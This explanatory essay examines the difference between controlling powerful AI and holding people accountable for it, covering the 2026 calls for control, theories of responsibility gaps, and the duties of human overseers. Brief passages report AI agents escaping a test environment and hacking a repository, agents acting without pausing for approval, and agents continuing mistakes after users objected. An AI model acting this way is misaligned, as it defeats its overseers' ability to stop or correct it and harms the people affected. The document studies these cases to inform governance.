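# Accountable and merely technical control of powerful AI

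## What control and accountability each require

Control of an AI system is the capacity to start, constrain, redirect or stop what the system does. Accountability is a relation between people in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or company board. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. An engineer may be able to shut a system down but owe nobody an explanation for leaving it on, while a manager may have to answer for a system that he or she can neither understand nor stop.

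On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched a joint statement calling for control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries signed it, as did the President of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A series of incidents prompted the statement. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had said in July that its AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, according to The Straits Times in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

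The signatories wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. These requests are not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first to sign, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

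Direction means deciding what a system is for, oversight means watching and reviewing what it does, and control means being able to change or stop what it does. A company could do all of this well and still refuse to tell anybody why it released a model that had failed a test. The three terms do not establish who must answer for a system, or to whom, and the signatories' demands leave most of that open too. Evaluators would gain access to models and governments would receive incident reports, but the signatories named no body that could summon a company's directors and no penalty for a bad answer. The institution they proposed comes closest to such a body and might help verify companies' claims, but it would convene states rather than companies.

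Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected on much the same ground. He argued that politicians overlook that they are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws and make developers liable, and he predicted that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Most of what he asked for is accountability for the people who own the machines, whereas the signatories had written about controlling the machines themselves.

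A second statement, in November, was slightly closer to his position. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), its supporters cited the September statement as groundwork and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to provide ways of interrupting their models and the participants supported clarifying responsibilities, but the French presidency's communiqué contained no system of sanctions.

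### Control and oversight

Writers on management confused control with oversight long before anyone applied the terms to AI. When Cullen and Brennan reviewed work on company boards in 2017, they found definitions that treated control, monitoring and oversight as the same thing. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) worry that this confusion has spread to AI regulation, where the European Union's AI Act and several international standards rely on human oversight without a settled definition of it. Manheim and Homewood start from an older definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight, by contrast, means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself.

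Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight by timing. Control happens before or while a system runs and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works by finding failures, repairing them or giving people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a bank provides a way to repair failures when it lets customers appeal an automated refusal to a human reviewer. Some oversight does aim at prevention. A team may attack a system before release to find its weak points, or software may alert an operator to an anomaly. But Manheim and Homewood point out that preventive oversight works only with control behind it, because the operator who receives the alert must have some means of acting on it.

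Control requires a known system, enough feedback, and either limits that engineers set in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough what to allow. The designers of a fuel-injection pump can meet these requirements because they can write down every state of the pump that matters. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model in an open environment, and Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone will ever control frontier systems robustly. Oversight instead requires the overseer to understand what goes into the system and what comes out, how its parts interact, and how it responds to change. Without that understanding, the overseer will miss failures.

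Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) treat understanding as part of control in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theory of how control and accountability should fit together. In their account, people have control over a situation when they can influence it, see what is going on and predict what will follow. By that measure, someone with a stop button has weak control if they cannot tell when to press it.

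Writers disagree over how much the word "oversight" covers. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, uses it for a designated authority that reviews evidence of what happened and connects it to consequences. If the September signatories meant the word this way, they were asking for something close to accountability, though they did not name the authority. They may have been asking only for monitoring and review if they meant it as Manheim and Homewood do. Kroll's broader sense obscures the difference between watching and being able to demand an answer, so "oversight" is better kept for watching and reviewing, with or without the power to intervene.

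### Accountability as a relation between actor and forum

Most of this literature uses the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave in 2007: "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and defend their actions to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers. The actor may then face consequences. Besides official forums such as regulators and courts, Grote and colleagues include employers, peers and civil society at large.

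Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to sort brain scans by urgency, and the system puts a stroke patient at the back of the queue. The hospital's medical director is the actor and the health inspectorate is the forum. The director first informs the inspectors what the system produced that night, who chose it and how the hospital tested it. She can do this only if somebody kept records, which Kroll treats as the working material of accountability. The inspectors then question her about what she left out, for instance why the hospital lowered an alarm threshold in March. Next they judge her conduct against a standard, and they might find that she chose the system with care but monitored it badly. The consequences could be a fine, an order to suspend the system, or formal clearance. Bovens says only that the actor "may" face consequences, so a forum that has the power to punish and decides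 against it has still held the actor to account.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires penalties. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, cite one writer who argued that the power to punish, by itself, better deserves the name, and others who describe accountability without enforcement between states, where no central government can impose sanctions. They argue that policy-makers use accountability to pursue four goals: compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. They consider a regime that lacks one of these a surrogate for accountability rather than no accountability at all. The UN institution in the September statement would be such a surrogate unless states gave it powers that the signatories did not mention.

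Novelli and colleagues also identify three conditions that must hold before anyone can be accountable. The first is recognition of authority, in which one side grants the other the authority to act, and the actor accepts that a forum may call it to account. Without this recognition, reporting is only a favour, as when a developer publishes a safety report voluntarily and may stop next year, however good the report. The second is that the actor must be open to interrogation from outside, since "to be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all". The third is that the arrangement must limit power, so that the forum's monitoring and evaluation restrain what the actor can do with the tasks it has been given.

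Novelli and colleagues list seven features that a reader can use to test any claim of accountability: the context, the range of conduct at issue, the agent who answers, the forum the agent answers to, the standards, the process and the implications. A promise of "accountable AI" that doesn't specify the forum or the implications omits the parts that place a burden on whoever makes the promise.

### Moral responsibility, liability and transparency

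According to Novelli and colleagues, moral responsibility may rest on a person's own judgement of what he or she did, but accountability always involves scrutiny from outside. A programmer may hold herself responsible for a fault that no one else will ever discover, yet be accountable to nobody for it. Conversely, an organisation may have to answer for a collective act although no single member deserves blame for it.

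Legal liability is a court-enforceable duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Courts are one kind of forum, and liability is one consequence they can impose. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it was not at fault. Liability can also be settled without an account of what happened, as when a company pays a claimant and explains nothing. Conversely, a minister who loses office over a failed computer system has faced consequences without being legally liable. Liability is often hard to impose for software. Kroll notes that vendors commonly disclaim liability for their products, and that claimants have trouble establishing it under product-safety law.

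Transparency provides only the information that accountability starts from. The Paris participants planned a public directory of test results that are not sensitive. Anyone could read it, but its readers would have no right to a reply from the developer. Transparency becomes part of accountability when a forum can ask why the developer released the model despite the published results, and can require an answer.

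### Delegation and many hands

Accountability usually follows from delegation, in which a principal gives an agent authority to act on the principal's behalf within stated limits. For example, a landlord who lives abroad lets an agency choose tenants for her flat and spend up to £500 on a repair without asking. The agency knows the flat better than she does. It also earns a fee on every new tenancy, so it has a reason to prefer tenants who move often. Agents may put their own interests ahead of the principal's, which economists and management scholars call the principal–agent problem. The landlord's right to see receipts, ask questions and dismiss the agency is meant to align the agency's interests with hers.

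The principal and the forum can be different bodies. If a tenant complains to an ombudsman about a housing agency, the agency must answer to the ombudsman, who did not hire it. Novelli and colleagues add that the principal typically sets the rules of the arrangement and the forum applies them.

In AI, the word "agent" also means a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payment systems. A company can give it tasks as the landlord does, but Grote and colleagues observe that, by today's legal standards, humans must still answer for the outcome.

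Delegation at least gives the forum a name to start from, whereas the problem of many hands arises when there are too many names. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in government in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. For example, a guest with a nut allergy falls ill after dinner in a restaurant. The person who took the booking noted the allergy in the wrong place, the waiter did not ask again, the cook used a sauce whose supplier had changed the recipe, and the manager had cancelled that month's training. Each contributed something small, but none of them alone made the guest ill, and each can point to the others.

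Kroll describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, for which no individual was held directly responsible. Thirty-seven seconds after takeoff, the backup copy of a piece of software crashed because it tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format. The active copy was running the same calculation and crashed almost at once. The guidance software then received bad data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could each have exposed the fault, and the inquiry spread responsibility among these functions.

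Kroll does not count this as a simple failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency bore responsibility as an organisation and engineering practice changed significantly afterwards. He also argues that a project can avoid the problem by making particular leaders answerable in advance. The problem of many hands is therefore partly the result of how people choose to organise their work. AI makes that choice harder because the work is spread across different firms. Grote and colleagues describe supply chains of data providers, companies that sell access to large models through the cloud, and intermediaries who interpret the output for its users.

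### Five conditions for a link between an act and a person

These authors emphasise different parts of the link between what an AI system does and a person who must answer for it. This reference draws five conditions from their work, though no single author proposes the whole list.

- Attribution: someone can trace the system's act to a person or organisation that caused it or is to blame for it. This comes from Kroll, who insists that answerability must correspond to one or the other, and from Thompson and Nissenbaum, whose problem of many hands is a failure of it.
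- Knowledge: that person understands the system well enough to see what it is doing. Manheim and Homewood ask this of overseers, and Grote and colleagues make it part of control.
- Power to intervene: the person can constrain, redirect or stop the system in time. The source is the definition of control that Manheim and Homewood adopt.
- A forum that can question: somebody outside has the standing to demand reasons. This is Bovens's forum, together with the interrogation and recognised authority of Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi.
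- Consequences: something can follow from a bad answer. Bovens has this in his definition, and Kroll builds it into his idea of oversight.

Attribution, knowledge and power to intervene tie a person to the system. The forum and the consequences tie that person to everyone else.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, thinks attribution is seldom the real difficulty. In a passage quoted in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis*, she argues that hacking or acquiring resources takes computing power, money and access rights, and that people grant all of these, so an AI agent does only what people or organisations first made possible. She is right that there are always people behind the act, but making an act possible connects someone to it only weakly. Dozens of people may have done so, and a forum still has to find one who knew what was happening or could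 have stopped it.

Courts do not always require all five conditions. Strict liability, for example, does not require proof that the defendant knew. This can be good policy because it compensates the victim and gives the defendant a reason to acquire the knowledge and power it lacked. It does less good when the defendant cannot acquire them, as when a clinic rents a sealed diagnostic system and is liable for its errors but has no way to prevent them.

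### When control and accountability fall to different people

The clinic is one of four possible cases. An actor may have control or lack it, and may be accountable or not.

| | Must answer to a forum | Answers to no forum |
|---|---|---|
| Has control | A loan officer can overrule a credit-scoring system and must justify refusals to an ombudsman. | A developer can switch its model off at any time, and nobody may demand its reasons for leaving it on. |
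| Lacks control | A pilot answers for the safety of a flight but cannot override faulty software, as in the Boeing 737 Max crashes. | A photographer whose pictures helped to train an image model cannot alter the model and owes nobody an explanation of it. |

The table's cells describe actors, and a single system can have actors in all of them. If everyone connected with a harmful system were in the photographer's position, there would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which no human meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Armies and governments, like the developer in the table, can have effective control and answer to nobody for it.

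Grote and colleagues propose a theory of why a mismatch between control and accountability is harmful as well as unfair. Control enables people to bring about good outcomes and avoid bad ones, and accountability motivates them to do so. Risk rises when someone has one without the other, as with the pilot, who has every motive to prevent a crash but lacks the means, or the developer, who has the means but may follow only its own interest. The two cases can also reinforce each other when an actor with control passes accountability to someone without it. Kroll sees this in accidents with autonomous systems, which investigators often attribute to "human error" even when the human had little real control over the machine.

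Grote and colleagues did not test this theory on AI. Their evidence comes from research on work and decision-making, and they concede that few studies have looked at people who must answer for what they cannot control. The existing findings fit their argument. Accountability causes less stress among employees who have more say over their own work. It reduces bias in people's decisions only if they understand the bias and its effects, so holding people accountable does not by itself give them the knowledge to do better.

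Machine learning makes the two harder to fit together because a system that keeps learning changes as people use it. Developers become less able to predict it, and users can affect it without understanding it. Grote and colleagues recall that Google's image-recognition software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and that the company reportedly responded by blocking the category. Outsiders could not tell whether the engineers had no better solution or the company had not spent enough on finding one. More research might fix the first problem, a lack of control, but the second, a lack of motive, calls for a forum that can impose penalties. A forum that cannot tell which problem it faces is likely to apply the wrong remedy.

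Grote and colleagues favour negotiation as the remedy. Developers, users and other parties would share information throughout a system's life and agree on who controls what and who answers for it, adjusting the division as the system changes. This suits a hospital and a supplier that need each other, but it is less convincing where one side can refuse. A developer with many customers has little reason to accept an obligation that it can assign to the customer by contract.

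## Whether learning systems leave no one responsible

Any agreement about who answers for an AI system rests on the assumption that someone can fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap*, the paper that gave the problem its name, that there may be no such person when machines learn.

He began with ordinary machines, for which responsibility follows control. A manufacturer's manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which puts the operator in control of it. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument runs as follows:

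1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do in the light of them. Responsibility therefore requires foresight and control.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it works, in response to surroundings that its maker does not choose.
3. Its maker therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
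4. Its operator often cannot either, because the machine works too fast, has more information than the operator, or stands in for an expert who was not available.
5. Nobody else has more control than these two, so nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in an office tower. The software learns by trial and error where to send idle lifts. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but not what a lift will do on a given afternoon. The mistake is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, because it guarantees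 nothing about the next journey.

This is a weak point. No machine or person is completely reliable, and a manufacturer who knows that some journeys will go badly has foreseen that some passenger will be stranded, though not which one. Much of the later debate is about whether a person has to foresee the particular event to be responsible, or only the kind of event.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in "Killer robots" (2007). If an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered, its programmers did not choose the target, the officer who sent it could not predict what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, but according to Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Sparrow thought the gap serious enough to justify a ban on autonomous robots.

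In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in criminal law. People who have been wronged want someone punished, but a robot cannot suffer punishment and there may be no human who deserves it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites his warning that people may therefore seek to punish a scapegoat. A responsibility gap can thus lead to the prosecution of the wrong person, as well as to no prosecution at all.

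### Four gaps in one accident

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. An invented case shows how they differ. A town council buys heating oil for its schools using a software company's AI agent, which learns from every order. Over the autumn, the agent learns to get a lower price by cancelling orders and placing them again a day later. In the first hard frost of January it cancels as usual, other buyers take the remaining stock, and the council pays £200,000 extra for an emergency delivery. Nobody at the council or the company had foreseen this.

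Matthias's gap is the one in culpability, meaning blame for wrongdoing based on what a person intended, knew or controlled. The council's purchasing officer, the company's engineers and the oil merchant each have a decent excuse. The officer followed the manual, the engineers tested the agent on a year of prices that happened to include no shortage, and the merchant's terms allowed cancellation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps like this long before machine learning, through the problem of many hands. AI makes them worse by adding a component that is hard to predict and explain.

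Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to answer when other people ask why. For example, a head teacher might ask the purchasing officer why the school had no heating, and the officer could only reply that the system cancelled the order. Even if the head teacher doesn't want to blame anyone, the officer can no longer make sense of her own part in what happened. People who expect such questions also tend to take more care.

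The gap in public accountability appears when the councillors summon the head of purchasing, who does not know how much risk the agent was set to accept for a lower price. An official used to make that decision. Now engineers at a private company make it when they set up the agent, and the company treats the settings as a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who ran welfare systems for some American states and could not or would not explain the systems' failures.

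Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, so this gap existed before January. The engineers measured the agent by the money it saved and considered keeping the schools warm to be the customer's job. The purchasing officer knew this was her job, but nobody had trained her to imagine what the agent might do.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the company explained the agent's reasoning in February, the officer could answer the head teacher, but nobody would have been better able to foresee the loss in January. Compensation would repay the council without requiring anyone to explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore prefer designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control, which depends on what a human overseer can know and do.

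### Critics of the gap

In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there is any gap. He argued that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to take in new technology. *Responsibility gaps and technology* similarly places the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology. On this view, the council needs no new concept to demand an apology, a corrected agent and a better contract.

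Champagne grants that flatly denying that gaps exist is at least consistent, but he thinks Matthias's examples settled the question. Matthias denied that anybody deserved blame, and a defender of his view can also reply that an apology and a corrected agent do not show otherwise. Tigard's view is more convincing about moral accountability and active responsibility, which people can rebuild by changing how they work, than about culpability for a past loss.

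Peter Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may arise and asks what harm they do. He rejects the obvious answer, that people who cannot be blamed have no reason to be careful. As Champagne quotes him, he argues that a gap can arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. If the software company skipped a test that any competent firm would have run, it is to blame, however autonomous its agent. If it took every reasonable precaution, it was already as careful as the threat of blame is meant to make it.

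Champagne first argues from the meaning of words. He compares a responsibility gap to a calamity, and says it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that troubles nobody. This shows only that something of value is missing, and he concedes that the gap may be a problem only "to some degree". His second answer is stronger. The usual evidence of negligence is the malfunction itself, so a charge of negligence fails if nobody can connect what the machine did with what its maker did. A duty of care deters people only if a forum can tell when they have breached it.

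However, Champagne bases this point on the assumption that a robot has autonomy close to free will, so that its choices have no causal link to its makers, and he says nobody has yet built such a robot. The agents that companies sell today get their habits from training, so investigators can look for carelessness in how a company trained, tested and released them, if somebody kept records. For these systems, Königs has the stronger argument about incentives, but he offers less to the victims, who may go without compensation.

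Simpson and Müller (2016) compare AI with bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone who built it took proper care, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. A test of technical feasibility would also leave engineers to judge themselves. Courts once relied on doctors in a similar way to decide what counted as medical negligence, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative.

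### Blame for deployment, and responsibility without blame

The culpable act may come well before the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame for the civilians it unlawfully kills. They say the same of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, if it then kills someone. Both foresaw that something of the kind could happen, though not the particular death. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that the engineers who build such systems are to blame, because engineers have less say in releasing them.

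Matthias anticipated this objection in a footnote. The lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and society may reasonably choose the program over no diagnosis at all. A patient who receives a false alarm is then harmed by a decision that was right.

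Both sides have a point, but about different cases. If the deployment was reckless, someone is to blame and there is no gap. Nobody is to blame for the harm if the deployment was justified, but that is also true of many ordinary accidents. Matthias himself says that if a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The remaining problem is who should bear the cost of justified risks. Ignorance is also becoming a weaker excuse. Since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, a company that sells AI agents can hardly claim it never imagined one would exceed its task.

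Another reply is to assign responsibility without looking for someone at fault. Under strict responsibility, the software company would owe the council £200,000 however careful it had been. Under vicarious responsibility, it would answer for its agent much as an employer answers for an employee. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person could volunteer in advance to take the blame for a robot's acts, and Maximilian Kiener has proposed that someone could do so afterwards.

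Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that deciding who pays does not establish who is responsible or how to prevent the next loss. A rich company can treat compensation as a running cost, and it pays nothing when a reckless deployment goes well by luck. This is a good argument against relying on liability alone, whatever form product liability law gives it, but it does not show that strict responsibility fails to compensate victims and encourage care, which is its purpose. Relying on people to volunteer to take responsibility is less useful, because those with the most to answer for can choose not to.

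In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley disputes a slogan from an old IBM presentation, which says that a computer can never be held accountable. He argues that companies can watch their software constantly, rewrite it after a mistake and replace every copy at once, whereas doing any of this to people would be monstrous. When a driverless Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco, people knew which company to complain to. He estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive away. Masley sees punishment as only a means to better behaviour, so he thinks nothing is lost if engineers can correct the behaviour directly.

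In this report's terms, most of what Masley describes is control and oversight of the software. The company is accountable only because its name is on the car and the public can put pressure on it. In the council's case, nobody outside had noticed the agent gambling with heating oil all autumn. A reader of Masley's post also objected that a driver can give reasons for what she did, even if she remembers them imperfectly, whereas an AI system may produce a plausible story unconnected to its actual computation. Matthias would add that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned, so they may not know exactly what their correction has changed. Still, Masley has shown that software can prevent accidents better than human drivers do, even when it leaves a gap in culpability. Someone who cares mainly about the number of accidents may think the gap is worth accepting.

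### A claimed proof of impossibility

In the preprint *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to replace such arguments with a theorem about groups of people and AI agents who influence one another. The theorem applies only if the influence runs in a loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In their hospital example, a diagnostic program passes its findings to a treatment program, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program.

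They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The least autonomous AI agent in the loop sets the figure for the whole loop, here called *A*. They then lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility:

- Attributability: only those whose actions made a difference to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
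- Foreseeability: nobody's share of responsibility can be larger than the probability of the outcome as that member could have judged it when acting. Someone who could see a 30 per cent chance bears at most 30 per cent.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The proof concerns an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect, so attributability assigns all the responsibility to them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, because every forecast depends on an AI agent whose choices are partly hidden from the others. In a loop of *n* members, their shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*), but completeness requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold that they call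 the accountability horizon. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. The hospital's score of 0.175 is well below it. A group of traders and trading programs scores 0.621, so its members can carry up to 3 × 0.379, or about 114 per cent of the responsibility, which is just enough to cover all of it. If greater autonomy in the programs raised the score to 0.7, the members could carry only 90 per cent, and a tenth would belong to nobody. In a third example, officials review what AI systems draft and send nothing back to the systems during the same decision. There is no loop, so the theorem sets no limit on autonomy.

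Tibebu and Shemtaga made up these scores for illustration, and nobody has yet measured a real system this way. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checked only whether the model is internally consistent.

Institutions have most reason to reject the foreseeability axiom. A drunk driver may have one chance in a thousand of killing someone on the way home. If he kills someone, then under the axiom he bears at most a thousandth of the responsibility. Courts ask whether he should have foreseen the danger, and they do not reduce his guilt in proportion to the odds. Taken literally, the axiom conflicts with completeness in almost any unlikely accident, with or without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, so they have partly assumed the sharp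 boundary they claim to find.

Common outcomes also pose a difficulty, because an outcome that happens nine times in ten is easy to foresee, however opaque the agents are. The appendix allows for this by including the outcome's ordinary frequency in its limit on foresight, but Tibebu and Shemtaga later arrive at 1 − *A*, which omits the frequency.

An institution could also give up other axioms. Vicarious responsibility drops attributability, since an employer may answer for something it did not do. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. An insurance fund drops completeness by paying for the part that nobody deserves to bear. Societies already accept an unassigned remainder in cases like the lost Mars vehicle, though Tibebu and Shemtaga regard one as a failure of governance. They cite joint and several liability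 as a legal precedent for sharing accountability across a group. Under that rule, each of several defendants may owe the full amount for a harm that nobody can divide.

Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only one way of dividing responsibility, in which each party's share depends on its foresight and nothing is left over. A forum could still summon the software company, question its directors and fine it. A tool that helps a supervisor understand an agent's beliefs can also help, because it lowers the agent's autonomy as Tibebu and Shemtaga define it. Their claim that no audit or transparency tool can remove the impossibility applies only while autonomy stays the same. Their most practical advice is to break the loop, for instance by preventing AI agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses within a single decision.

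### Making the AI system answer for itself

The theorem assigns shares of responsibility to machines as well as people. Two of the three members of the hospital loop are programs, so if all three predicted an outcome equally well, the programs would bear two thirds of the responsibility for it. This allocation is useful only if software can bear responsibility.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that an AI agent itself could be held responsible for harm. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as it finds useful, so an AI agent could face sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. Their model is maritime law, in which a court can arrest a ship, sell it and pay the claimants when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They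 imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. A court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that claimants could find it.

The main objection to sanctioning an AI agent is that sanctions are supposed to change behaviour. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, point out that liability deters only those who are susceptible to blame. Champagne likewise doubts that anyone can deter a robot that feels no pain. Leibo and colleagues could reply that seizing the agent's money compensates the victims and arresting its software stops the harm, whatever the agent feels. That is true, but both measures only control a machine, and neither provides anyone who can explain why it was running.

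Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that "electronic personhood", which the European Parliament considered in 2017, would draw attention away from the people who ought to make systems safe. The comparison with ships supports them, because arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, but nobody would feel the loss of an agent without an owner. If the agent does have an owner, legal personhood could let that owner leave the debts with the software. A court would need the power to hold whoever released the agent liable, and a register would have to name that person as well as the agent.

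## The person assigned to oversee an AI system

Organisations often try to keep a person answerable for an AI system's decisions by appointing someone to check them. Suppose a city uses an AI system to recalculate housing benefit whenever a claimant's income changes, and a benefits officer reviews some of the decisions before payments go out each evening. One morning the system halves a cleaner's benefit because it mistook a lump sum of six months' back pay for her new monthly wage.

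To prevent the cut, the reviewer must notice the decision, understand it, judge it and intervene in time. She can notice it only if the case reaches her screen with the payslip attached. To understand it, she needs training in how the system treats irregular income and a record of what it calculated. To judge it, she must know the benefit rules and have time to form her own opinion. To intervene by the evening, she needs a working button and a manager who will not punish her for slowing down the queue.

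If the reviewer fails at any one step, the error gets through. If she succeeded nine times in ten at each step, she would complete all four only about two times in three. A second reviewer may find an error that the first missed through inattention. But, as Manheim and Homewood point out, further review does not help when the reviewers do not understand enough to recognise that kind of error.

AI agents make it harder to intervene in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported failures, includes agents that finished consequential actions faster than anyone could react or never paused for approval. In one case, an agent that builds apps for the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went out with the mistake before anyone caught it, and one of them exposed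 18,697 user records.

Even an overseer who reacts in time may not be able to stop an agent. The same collection has 42 incidents in which people failed to regain control of less autonomous systems. In 25 of them, the agent continued or escalated its mistake after the user objected. Because the collection includes only reported incidents, it does not establish how often agents ignore objections, but it does show that overseers need a way to stop the system even when it ignores them.

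*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because checking the finished output does not reliably reveal their errors. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can supervise some tasks this way. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often do not understand the effects, so watching the changes in real time achieves little. For such tasks, an organisation has to rely on tests and on limits that it sets before the agent starts.

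### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners used it without a detailed theory of its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that a person can be "in the loop" and still have too little information or too few options to control anything, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Their theory adapts an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

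Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions. One of these, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The system must give the right answer, and that answer must be one that would change if the reasons or facts changed. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

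In the housing office, one relevant reason is that people should not lose their homes over a temporary change in income. If the cleaner's payment had been a permanent rise, a cut might have been right. The system would have made the same cut in both cases, so it responds to the size of a payment and not to what the claimant can afford. The theory counts human operators as part of the system, so the reviewer can restore tracking in the cases she sees, but in all the others tracking depends on the software.

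Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. The reviewer knows that claimants will blame her, because her name is on the letters, but nobody has told her how the system treats back pay. An engineer at the supplier knows how it treats back pay, but regards benefit decisions as the city's business. Neither meets both requirements. The city could close this gap by training the reviewer, or by making the engineer answer for how the system treats irregular income.

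Under the theory, the reviewer also has a duty to check in advance that the system will let her do her job properly, and designers have a duty to make this check possible. The first duty suits an airline pilot, who can refuse to fly an unsafe aircraft. It is harsher on a junior official who may lose her job if she refuses to use a badly designed screen, so in practice her employer should have this duty instead.

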